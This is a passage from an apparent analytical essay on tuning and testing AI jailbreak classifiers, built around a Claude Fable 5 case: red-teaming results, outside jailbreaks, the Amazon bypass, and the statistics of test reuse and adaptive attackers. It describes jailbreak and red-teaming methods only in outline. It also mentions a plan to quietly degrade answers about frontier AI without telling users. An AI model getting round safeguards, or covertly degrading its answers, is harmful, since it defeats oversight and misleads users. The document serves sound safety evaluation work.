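The developer then needs examples on both sides of each line. For Fable's cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with exchanges that broke the policy and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because these make widespread abuse possible. For attack tests, it wrote offensive tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if Fable failed one, the likely reason was a refusal or a block rather than a lack of skill.

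Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how attacks on one version shaped the next. The company trained the first version on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules. This version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 0.38% to the refusal rate on harmless requests and 23.7% to the computing required. Further attacks exploited its use of separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. Anthropic replaced these classifiers with one that reads both, which more than halved the successful jailbreaks by human testers but required 50% more computing.

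To reduce computation, Anthropic split the screening into two stages. A lightweight probe of the model's internal activity checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one only triggers a closer look. The full system increased compute by about 1% and refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the same two-stage design.

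### Setting the cutoff

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and the developer is choosing between two cutoffs for the same classifier.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 1 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.5% | 5% |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 5,000 | about 50,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught | about 53 | about 505 |

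Under either setting, nearly everyone the system blocks is harmless, because harmful requests are so rare. Moving from A to B stops 4 more harmful requests and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones. If $H$ is the expected harm from one missed request and $c$ is the cost of blocking one harmless request, B is better when

$$
4H > 45{,}000\,c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad H > 11{,}250\,c
$$

A request that could advance a biological weapon easily meets this condition, but a request to find a bug that any free scanner would catch probably doesn't. The right cutoff therefore differs between subjects and changes with $H$ and $c$. A developer can reduce $c$ by sending a blocked request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, so the user still gets an answer.

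Commercial pressure moves the cutoff back towards A. Customers notice a wrong block at once, complain, and may leave. A missed harmful request looks like any other answered request, and any victims are usually strangers to the company. A developer that considers only the effects it sees will therefore count most of $c$ and little of $H$.

Before a launch, the pressure can instead be to block more requests. A developer with an unrefined classifier can release a strong model sooner by blocking almost everything near the dangerous subjects. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests it blocks to be more certain of catching the harmful ones. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its June announcement, Anthropic presented the conservative tuning as a way to release the model both safely and quickly.

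### Attacking, retraining and stopping

For Fable 5, Anthropic built an automated red-teamer from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. It had up to 400 turns to steer the target through a short offensive task and could back up whenever the safeguards blocked it. The red-teamer completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, and 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

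Anthropic also repeatedly added attacks from its internal automated red-teamers to the classifiers' training data, and it had developed the Opus 4.7 agent as part of its work on improving the classifiers. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the agent behind the 5% also supplied training attacks. If it did, the classifiers had already trained on its attacks, and an unfamiliar attacker would probably do better.

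Some outside testers got further. Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8, running with safeguards very similar to Fable's, to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed the attack on an earlier version of the safeguards, and because of the tuning in between, it needed five days to adapt the attack to the launch version.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the launch version of Fable. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through long tasks. The institute warned that the time spent doesn't measure Fable's relative robustness, because the testing window was short and the institute had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

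Other testers fared worse. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success, and a pre-launch bounty produced no universal jailbreak. Another partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable complied with none. This last result is weaker than it looks because public jailbreaks are the easiest for a developer to collect and train against.

A developer also has to decide when to stop tuning. Anthropic called the safeguards "now robust enough for a general release", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. The company expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it published no required score, and the UK institute was still testing them at release. Without a pass mark published in advance, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards had met a standard or were the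 best available by the launch date.

### One model, sold with and without strong safeguards

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to a handful of organisations because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Less than three months later, it released a public model of the same class (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

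Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out together on 9 June and share the same weights. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending critical software. Anthropic's cyber tests of Mythos 5 show what Fable 5's safeguards had to block. In a test of exploiting known Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, so a working exploit here wouldn't be enough to take over a real user's computer. Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers but still added stronger safeguards. On biology, it wrote that the unsafeguarded model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

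Anthropic published no separate scores for Fable on these cyber tests. The classifiers fired consistently on all of them, and most interfaces sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so Fable performed almost identically to that model. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They did so after an average of 27 turns, so the stronger model had usually done some of the work before the block. An attacker who got past the classifiers completely could gain roughly the difference between 8.8% and 88.4%.

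The safety margin soon affected users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" was enough to move a user to the weaker model. Anthropic had also planned to degrade Fable's answers on building frontier AI models without telling the user. After an outcry from researchers, it announced within days that it would openly switch such users to Opus 4.8. Anthropic changed this safeguard because of public criticism, although no test had failed.

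People also disagreed about what counted as a jailbreak. Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information out of Fable on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that he had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, which leaves the separate classifiers in place. It also said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable and that the rest was general information already available publicly.

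### The Amazon report and the export order

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that calls to Washington about the finding directly preceded a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei told senior officials that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a full jailbreak. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

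On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government placed export controls on both models. The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the order might be the result of a "misunderstanding" and argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law.

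Over the following two weeks, Anthropic went through the tuning loop again, this time with the government involved. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an improved classifier that Anthropic trained to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. The new classifier blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

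The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tested the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both sets of safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", but gives no scores. Because this assessment also covers the old safeguards that Amazon had bypassed, it supports the system as a whole but doesn't show how much the new classifier added.

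### What "over 99%" certifies

The 99% figure shows that one known technique now rarely works. Anthropic trained the classifier to block behaviour described in Amazon's report and tested it with the technique from the same report, so the figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block an unreported technique. Anthropic also doesn't state how many attempts the figure is based on. Even if the classifier blocked every attempt, it would take about 300 independent attempts to show with 95% confidence that the block rate is above 99%. Anthropic says that in the small fraction of cases that get through, the information isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

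Anthropic's argument that Fable was safe to sell again depends more on its claim that the bypass was never serious. Anthropic tested less capable models, and many of them, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. An attacker who used Amazon's technique for these tasks could have gotten the same help from a less guarded model.

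Anthropic also argued that a wide safety margin limits the harm from minor jailbreaks. It divides jailbreaks into three kinds. Minor ones get a probably harmless request past the classifiers, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. If the classifiers block many requests beyond the dangerous ones, a minor jailbreak gives an attacker little of value, and the attacker still has to get past the remaining blocks. Anthropic considered every Fable jailbreak reported by 30 June to be minor.

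The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the flaws Amazon's researchers happened to use, but it doesn't show whether the same technique would have worked on a harder target that only a Mythos-class model can exploit. Testing this would require applying the technique to tasks the weaker models fail, and Anthropic describes no such test. The question seems to matter, because the UK institute extended its own jailbreak from single answers to several steps of an attack in about two days.

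The exploit demonstration also doesn't fit well in the minor category. Anthropic's policy treats finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other models can find it, but it classes exploits as high-risk and aims to block them, with no such exception. Tests of weaker models suggest that the demonstration may have been useless to an attacker, but the classifiers still let through a type of output that they were supposed to block.

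Outsiders disagreed about how much the bypass mattered. The government treated it as a national security problem serious enough to withdraw a commercial product. Three days after the order, cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift the ban, according to a story linked by Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no agreed measure to settle the disagreement, and began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It also opened a programme for researchers to report new jailbreaks.

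### Loosening the biology blocks

At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but accepted it because waiting for a refined classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

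Anthropic went back to the first step of the loop and rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which was Opus 5 by the time of the update.

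An 85% cut in blocked requests can come from a better classifier, which separates harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately, or from a looser cutoff, which lets more of both through. Anthropic attributes the cut to a better classifier, but we can't tell from the 85% figure alone. In the example of a million requests, setting B blocks about 50,000 harmless requests and 99 harmful ones, so an 85% cut would leave about 7,500 blocks. Those could include all 99 harmful requests or none, because harmful requests make up only about 0.2% of the original blocks. We would need the miss rates before and after the change to tell the two explanations apart, and Anthropic published neither.

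On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which met or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests. A harmful request that the classifier misses can do more harm with a more capable model, so $H$ rises and the best cutoff for an unchanged classifier moves towards B. Blocking fewer requests on a stronger model is therefore justified only if the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or if wrong blocks have become much more harmful.

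## Why a test used for tuning overstates safety

A developer that tunes its safeguards in rounds reports the score of the version it kept, and it kept that version partly because the score was good. Every score depends partly on luck, since another batch of prompts would have given a slightly different number. Choosing by score favours versions that were lucky, and their luck won't repeat on the next batch. Statisticians studied this effect before chatbots existed, and their results give a rough idea of how much a tuned score overstates a safeguard's effectiveness.

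### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect in business decisions. Analysts estimate the value of several investments, and an executive picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen investment returns less than estimated, even if the analysts' estimates are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. This happens because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be much too high.

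A developer choosing among safeguards picks the one with the lowest measured failure rate. Suppose there are 20 candidates, each of which really lets through 5% of harmful prompts, and the developer tests each on its own random batch of 200 harmful prompts. A typical candidate fails on 10 of them, but chance spreads the counts with a standard deviation of about 3. The lowest of the 20 counts will be 4.7 on average, a failure rate of about 2.4%. The chosen safeguard therefore looks about twice as good as a typical candidate, even though all 20 are equally good. On 200 new harmful prompts, it should fail on 10 on average.

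The table gives the expected score of the best candidate when every candidate has a true failure rate of 5%.

| Candidates tried | 200 prompts each | 2,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 3.8% |

Using ten times as many prompts cuts the error by a factor of about three. Trying more candidates increases the error, but each additional candidate adds less than the one before.

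The proof needs only two comparisons. Let $r_i$ be the true failure rate of candidate $i$ and $\hat r_i$ its measured rate, and assume that each measured rate is right on average. Call the chosen candidate $c$ and the truly best candidate $b$. The developer chose $c$ because it had the lowest measured rate, so $\hat r_c \le \hat r_b$. No candidate is truly better than $b$, so $r_c \ge r_b$. Together these give

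$$
r_c - \hat r_c \;\ge\; r_b - \hat r_b
$$

The right side averages zero, because $b$ is the best candidate whatever the test shows. The left side is the amount by which the chosen safeguard is worse than its score, so it averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through the proof, adds that this average is zero only if the test is certain to pick the best candidate.

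Twenty identical candidates are the worst case, because the test can only choose among them by luck. When the candidates differ, the best one wins more often and the winning score is less inflated. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were one standard deviation of the test error apart. The best option won 73% of the time, and the winner's score exceeded its true value by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 for three identical options. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Real differences between candidates therefore reduce the inflation less than the original paper suggested.

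The overstatement also shrinks when candidates fail on the same prompts. If a developer tests all 20 safeguards on the same 200 prompts, an easy batch improves every candidate's score and gives none of them an advantage. In the extreme case where all 20 fail on the same prompts, the winner's expected failure rate is the true 5%. Successive versions of one safeguard probably share many failures, so 2.4% exaggerates the effect for them.

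When a developer picks the safeguard with the fewest failures, luck makes the product look safer than it is. The same effect makes a capability estimate more cautious when the developer counts a model's highest score, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, because luck then makes the model look more capable than it is.

### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the measured value as one piece of evidence and combine it with what the analyst believed beforehand, using Bayes' rule. In the simplest version, the developer knows that safeguards of this kind fail at an average rate $m$, that their true rates vary around $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and that the test has a standard error of $\sigma$. The corrected estimate is

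$$
\tilde r = w\,\hat r + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}
$$

In the example, $m$ is 5% and $\sigma$ is about 1.5 percentage points. If true rates vary by 1 point, $w$ is about 0.3, and a measured rate of 2.4% gives an estimate of 4.2%. If they vary by 3 points, $w$ is about 0.8, and the estimate is 2.9%. If the candidates all have the same true rate, $w$ is zero and the estimate is 5%.

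The correction can change which candidate looks safest. Suppose true failure rates vary by 2 points, and one safeguard failed on 60 of 2,000 prompts (3%) while another failed on 1 of 50 (2%). The corrected estimates are about 3.1% and 4.1%, so the developer should prefer the first. The second estimate changes more because 50 prompts provide little evidence about its true failure rate.

The method's weakness is that someone has to supply $m$ and $\tau$. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) raises this objection and turns to methods that don't need a probability distribution. A developer that assumes too much variation among its safeguards will correct too little. For a new kind of safeguard on a new model, the past rates needed to set $m$ may not exist.

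A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the best-scoring safeguard on one batch of prompts and then measuring it on another batch that played no part in the choice. The luck in the first batch is independent of the luck in the second, so the second score is right on average, and the developer needs no prior beliefs. But this leaves fewer prompts for choosing the safeguard, and the second batch gives an unbiased score only once. If the developer dislikes the result, changes the safeguard and measures again on the same batch, it has started to use that batch to choose as well.

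### When each question depends on the last answer

The 20 candidates existed before the test began, but in the tuning loop the developer builds each version in response to the last result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began the formal study of this situation, which they call adaptive data analysis, in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

Consider first what holds without adaptation. A developer fixes $k$ questions in advance, such as the failure rates of $k$ safeguards, and answers them all with the same $n$ random prompts. The standard guarantee is

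$$
\Pr[\text{some answer is off by more than } \varepsilon] \;\le\; 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}
$$

The factor $k$ comes from adding up the chance of a bad error on each of the $k$ questions. The exponential shrinks so fast as $\varepsilon$ grows that a small increase in $\varepsilon$ offsets a large increase in $k$. The largest error therefore grows only like $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. With 10,000 prompts and 1,000 questions, every answer is within 2.3 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence.

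The guarantee applies only to questions chosen before the prompts were drawn. A developer that has seen earlier answers knows something about this batch, so its next question can depend on the batch's quirks. For such a question, the batch is no longer a random sample. With $k$ questions and $n$ prompts, the error can then grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Ignoring constants, that is 10 percentage points with 10,000 prompts and only 100 questions.

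*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how this happens in a contest where a contestant guesses $n$ hidden labels, each 0 or 1, and sees a score after every attempt. The contestant submits random guesses, keeps those that scored better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. By luck alone, each guess kept has an edge of about $1/\sqrt n$ on this set of labels. A majority vote over about $k$ such guesses multiplies the edge by about $\sqrt k$, to $\sqrt{k/n}$. In the paper's experiment, the contest scored submissions on 4,000 labels and left another 8,000 unused. The attack got a strongly inflated score on the 4,000 and did no better than chance on the rest.

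An honest analyst can make the same mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which each data point had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could predict the label more than half the time. The analyst had 10,000 points for training and 10,000 in a holdout, a set reserved for checking results. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the holdout. Checking each attribute against the holdout was a reasonable precaution, but it also selected the attributes that happened to fit the holdout.

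A developer may try hundreds of small rule changes, keep each one that lowers the failure count on its standard test, and release the combination. Each improvement in the score seems negligible, but together they add up to an inflated score.

A developer can avoid this problem by using a fresh batch of prompts for every question, but the number of prompts then grows in proportion to the number of questions. Dwork and colleagues showed that if the developer instead adds random noise to each answer, the number of prompts needed grows only with the square root of the number of questions. Other researchers proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no computationally efficient method can use $n$ prompts to accurately answer more than roughly $n^2$ questions if the person asking deliberately chooses questions to make it fail.

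### The reusable holdout

Noise helps by providing differential privacy, a property first developed to protect personal data. An answer is differentially private if replacing any one item in the data would barely change the probability of getting that answer. Someone who sees only such answers can learn about the data as a whole but very little about individual items, which makes it hard to fit a safeguard to the test.

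The 2015 paper turns this into an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can do anything with the training set but reaches the holdout only through these steps:

1. The algorithm computes the score of the analyst's new version on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
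4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst who isn't overfitting learns only that the training score was about right. The algorithm reveals information about the holdout mainly when it corrects a training score, so the budget limits the number of corrections. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the coin-toss experiment, this algorithm stopped the classifier from overfitting to the holdout.

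The proof requires far more data than a safeguard test has. For 100 questions, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, it needs about 1.4 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 items and looser settings. But a developer with a few hundred carefully written prompts can't claim the guarantee.

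"Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse" also describes a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no. The same logic applies well to testing a safeguard. Suppose an outside tester holds the prompts and says only "pass" or "fail", and the developer submits up to $k$ versions, stopping at the first pass. Until then, every answer has been "fail", so the developer has learned nothing that distinguishes one prompt from another. The chance that a bad safeguard passes by luck is then at most $k$ times the chance for a single attempt, just as if the developer had fixed all $k$ versions in advance.

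The tester can allow for repeated attempts by setting a stricter pass mark. With 200 prompts, a safeguard whose true failure rate is 5% has a 2.6% chance of failing on four or fewer, so allowing up to four failures is reasonable for a single attempt. If the developer may try 20 times, the tester should allow only two failures, to keep the total chance of a lucky pass under 5%. A developer that tests itself, allows five failures and sets no limit on attempts has a 72% chance of passing at least one of 20 safeguards with that 5% failure rate.

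### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed their algorithm for contests such as those on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best predictive model and a public leaderboard shows each team's score. Their idea was to publish a new score only when it is clearly better than the last. The Ladder works as follows:

1. It stores the best score published so far and a step size, such as 1 percentage point.
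2. It measures each new submission on the test set.
3. If the submission beats the stored score by more than the step, the Ladder rounds the new score to the nearest step, publishes it and stores it.
4. If not, it publishes the old score again.

Suppose five successive safeguards score 5.0%, 4.6%, 4.4%, 3.9% and 3.7%. The Ladder publishes 5%, 5%, 5%, 4% and 4%. The developer doesn't learn that the second and third versions did slightly better, so it can't build on differences that may be due to chance.

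The guarantee holds because an error rate can fall by a full step only a limited number of times, at most 100 with a step of 1 point. The published scores can therefore follow only a limited number of sequences, however many versions the developer submits. The standard guarantee for fixed questions applies to every version that could appear in any of those sequences. The largest error scales as $((\log k)/n)^{1/3}$. With 10,000 test items, and leaving out constants, the three rates compare as follows.

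| Questions asked | Fixed in advance | Adaptive, exact scores | Adaptive, with the Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points | 3.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 2.1 points | 10 points | 7.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 32 points | 8.8 points |

The formulas leave out constants, so only the growth down each column is meaningful. The figures for exact scores describe someone who exploits the test as well as possible. An ordinary developer would distort the results less.

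Blum and Hardt also wrote a version that sets its own step with a statistical test. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality contest, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard. It resisted the majority-vote attack, while scores under Kaggle's method inflated quickly as the number of submissions grew.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the Ladder needs a test set that grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. A company faces a similar requirement when several teams tune their own safeguards against one shared test, unless all the teams share one ladder.

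A safeguard team that adopts Thresholdout or the Ladder loses its most useful feedback, the list of prompts that got through, which shows what to fix. The algorithms are reliable because they don't reveal that list. A developer can have both the list and a reliable measurement by using one set of prompts to find and fix problems and another, scored through one of these algorithms, to measure progress.

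### No failures in a thousand prompts

A well-tuned safeguard may block every prompt in its test. That doesn't mean its failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result is approximately

$$
p = \frac{3}{n}
$$

because $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean result on 1,000 random prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, since the same formula gives both numbers. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, a developer needs about three million prompts without a failure.

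The rule depends on four assumptions that safeguard tests often break. One is that the prompts are independent. If a team generates 20 variations of each of 50 templates, and all the variations of a template succeed or fail together, the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 50 independent ones. The bound then rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

The developer must also have settled on the safeguard before running the test. If it tried 20 versions on the test and reports the one with a clean result, the bound roughly doubles to 0.6%. That figure accounts only for choosing among versions. If the developer trained the safeguard on the test prompts, the rule gives no bound, because a filter that memorised those 1,000 prompts and blocked nothing else would get a perfect score.

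Third, the graders must recognise failures. If they miss half of the harmful answers, the true failure rate could be 0.6% even when the test records no failures.

The last assumption is that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the safeguard will receive. For accidental harm from ordinary users, a developer can come close to this by sampling real traffic. An attacker, though, reads each refusal, changes his approach and tries again, so his later attempts are more likely to succeed than his earlier ones. When he finds a wording that works, he can reuse it, and the safeguard may fail on it close to 100% of the time even if its average failure rate over all harmful prompts is 0.3%. The rule is then little help in predicting his success, because it bounds an average over prompts he has no reason to send.

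### Evidence that reusing a test does little harm

These results describe the worst case. In practice, machine learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, and the best evidence suggests that this has done little harm.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. They repeated the original process as closely as they could, including the source of the images and the instructions to labellers. When they ran old and new models on both versions, accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test. The best ImageNet model scored 83% on the original test and 72% on the new one.

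Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting from test reuse, which the theory predicts, was an unlikely explanation for the drops. They split each drop into three parts: random error from the finite size of the new test, overfitting to the old test, and a difference between the kinds of images in the two tests. Random error was only about 1 point. To separate the other two, they compared models of different ages. Later models came after more years of tuning against the same images, so overfitting should have made them lose more accuracy on the new images, but they lost less. The ranking of the models barely changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one (1.7 for CIFAR-10). Keeping only the easiest of the new images also recovered almost all of the original ImageNet accuracy.

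In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for the effect in 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, used for the scores contestants see during the contest, and a private part, used to decide the winner. A submission that has overfitted should do better on the public part than on the private part. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores agreed closely. Where the best submissions showed signs of overfitting, the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

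The few exceptions had unusual tests. One didn't split its public and private data properly at random, another took all its data from seven people, and a third had a public test set of only 90 items. Gaps too large to be explained by chance were also more common than would be expected without overfitting, especially among the top 10% of submissions. On a very large test set, though, even a tiny gap is unlikely to be chance. So some overfitting probably occurs, but in these contests it was too small to matter. This corrects the 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues, which cited Kaggle contests as clear evidence of overfitting.

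There are two good explanations for why reusing a test inflates scores less in practice than theory predicts. Mania et al. (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy would imply. Testing a thousand similar models therefore gives far fewer chances of a lucky score than testing a thousand independent ones. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who use a test only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are, in effect, running the Ladder algorithm by hand.

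### How much of this carries over to safeguards

The similarity argument applies to safeguards. Successive versions of a classifier share most of their training data and usually their architecture, so choosing among them inflates the score less than choosing among 20 unrelated safeguards. Recht's finding about rankings also suggests that if one version blocks clearly more than another on a reused test, it will probably block more on a new test of the same kind, provided the developer hasn't trained on the reused test. A developer can therefore use an old test to choose between versions with some confidence.

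A release decision depends on the failure rate itself, though, and error rates did change in the image experiments. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5% on new photographs that the researchers had tried hard to make equivalent to the original test, even though nobody had seriously overfitted. If the error rate can nearly triple on a careful copy of a test of ordinary photographs, a developer can't assume that its failure rate on one set of harmful prompts will hold on another set written to the same instructions.

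The main reason to doubt a reused test is that safeguard developers train on the prompts that got through, as Anthropic did with attacks from its automated red-teamers. When those prompts are reused as a test, they measure how well the classifier learned its training examples. Kaggle contestants, by contrast, saw only a score and never learned which items they had got wrong. The theory of adaptive analysis describes how information leaks slowly through scores, but here the developer has the items themselves. The old test is still useful as a regression test, which checks that a known hole stays closed.

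The contests also penalized overfitting to the public set, because scores on the private set determined who won. A developer preparing a launch benefits from a low failure rate on the test it chose and faces no comparable check at release. The researchers Recht and colleagues studied are a closer match, since they competed to publish high scores. But they all used the same public test, and anyone could run their models on new images to see if their scores were inflated.

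Small errors matter more when the event being measured is rare. Overstating accuracy by half a percentage point makes little difference for a classifier that is right 83% of the time. But if a developer reports that 0.1% of attacks succeed and the true rate is 0.6%, attacks succeed six times as often as reported. Safeguard tests can also be small. Bowen and colleagues used 39 requests, which is closer in size to the Kaggle contest with 90 public items than to ImageNet.

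Both reassuring studies drew their new test items from the same kind of source as the old ones. Kaggle's public and private items came from one shuffled pool, and Recht and colleagues went back to the same photo collections. Nobody chose photographs to make the classifiers fail, but an attacker chooses inputs to make a safeguard fail and can keep doing so after the developer has stopped tuning.

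## Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A tester can run a safeguard against a list of attacks that already exists, or can watch how the safeguard responds and change the attack until something works. Let $f(x)=1$ if prompt $x$ gets past the safeguard, and 0 if it doesn't. A fixed list of $n$ prompts measures an average:

$$
\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)
$$

An attacker needs only one prompt that works. If he has $B$ attempts, his chance of success is

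$$
\Pr\Big[\max_{t \le B} f(x_t) = 1\Big]
$$

and he chooses each $x_t$ after seeing the replies to the earlier ones. A low $\hat r$ puts no limit on this probability, because the list may not contain anything like the prompt he ends up with.

Whether an attack is adaptive depends on whether it uses feedback from the target, not on how elaborate it is. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, apply this rule strictly. They count an attack as fixed if a language model rewrites the prompt once without seeing the target's reply, or if the tester wrote all the follow-up messages in a conversation in advance.

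Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that only adaptive tests can show whether a defence works. Computer security researchers have long assumed that attackers know how a defence is built and have plenty of computing power. By that standard, a defence that a cluster of processors can beat in 24 hours isn't secure. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignore how hard each defence is to break, but that difficulty matters a lot when the attacker is one person with a small budget. An adaptive result is most useful when the tester also reports who attacked, for how long and with what access.

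### How far scores fall

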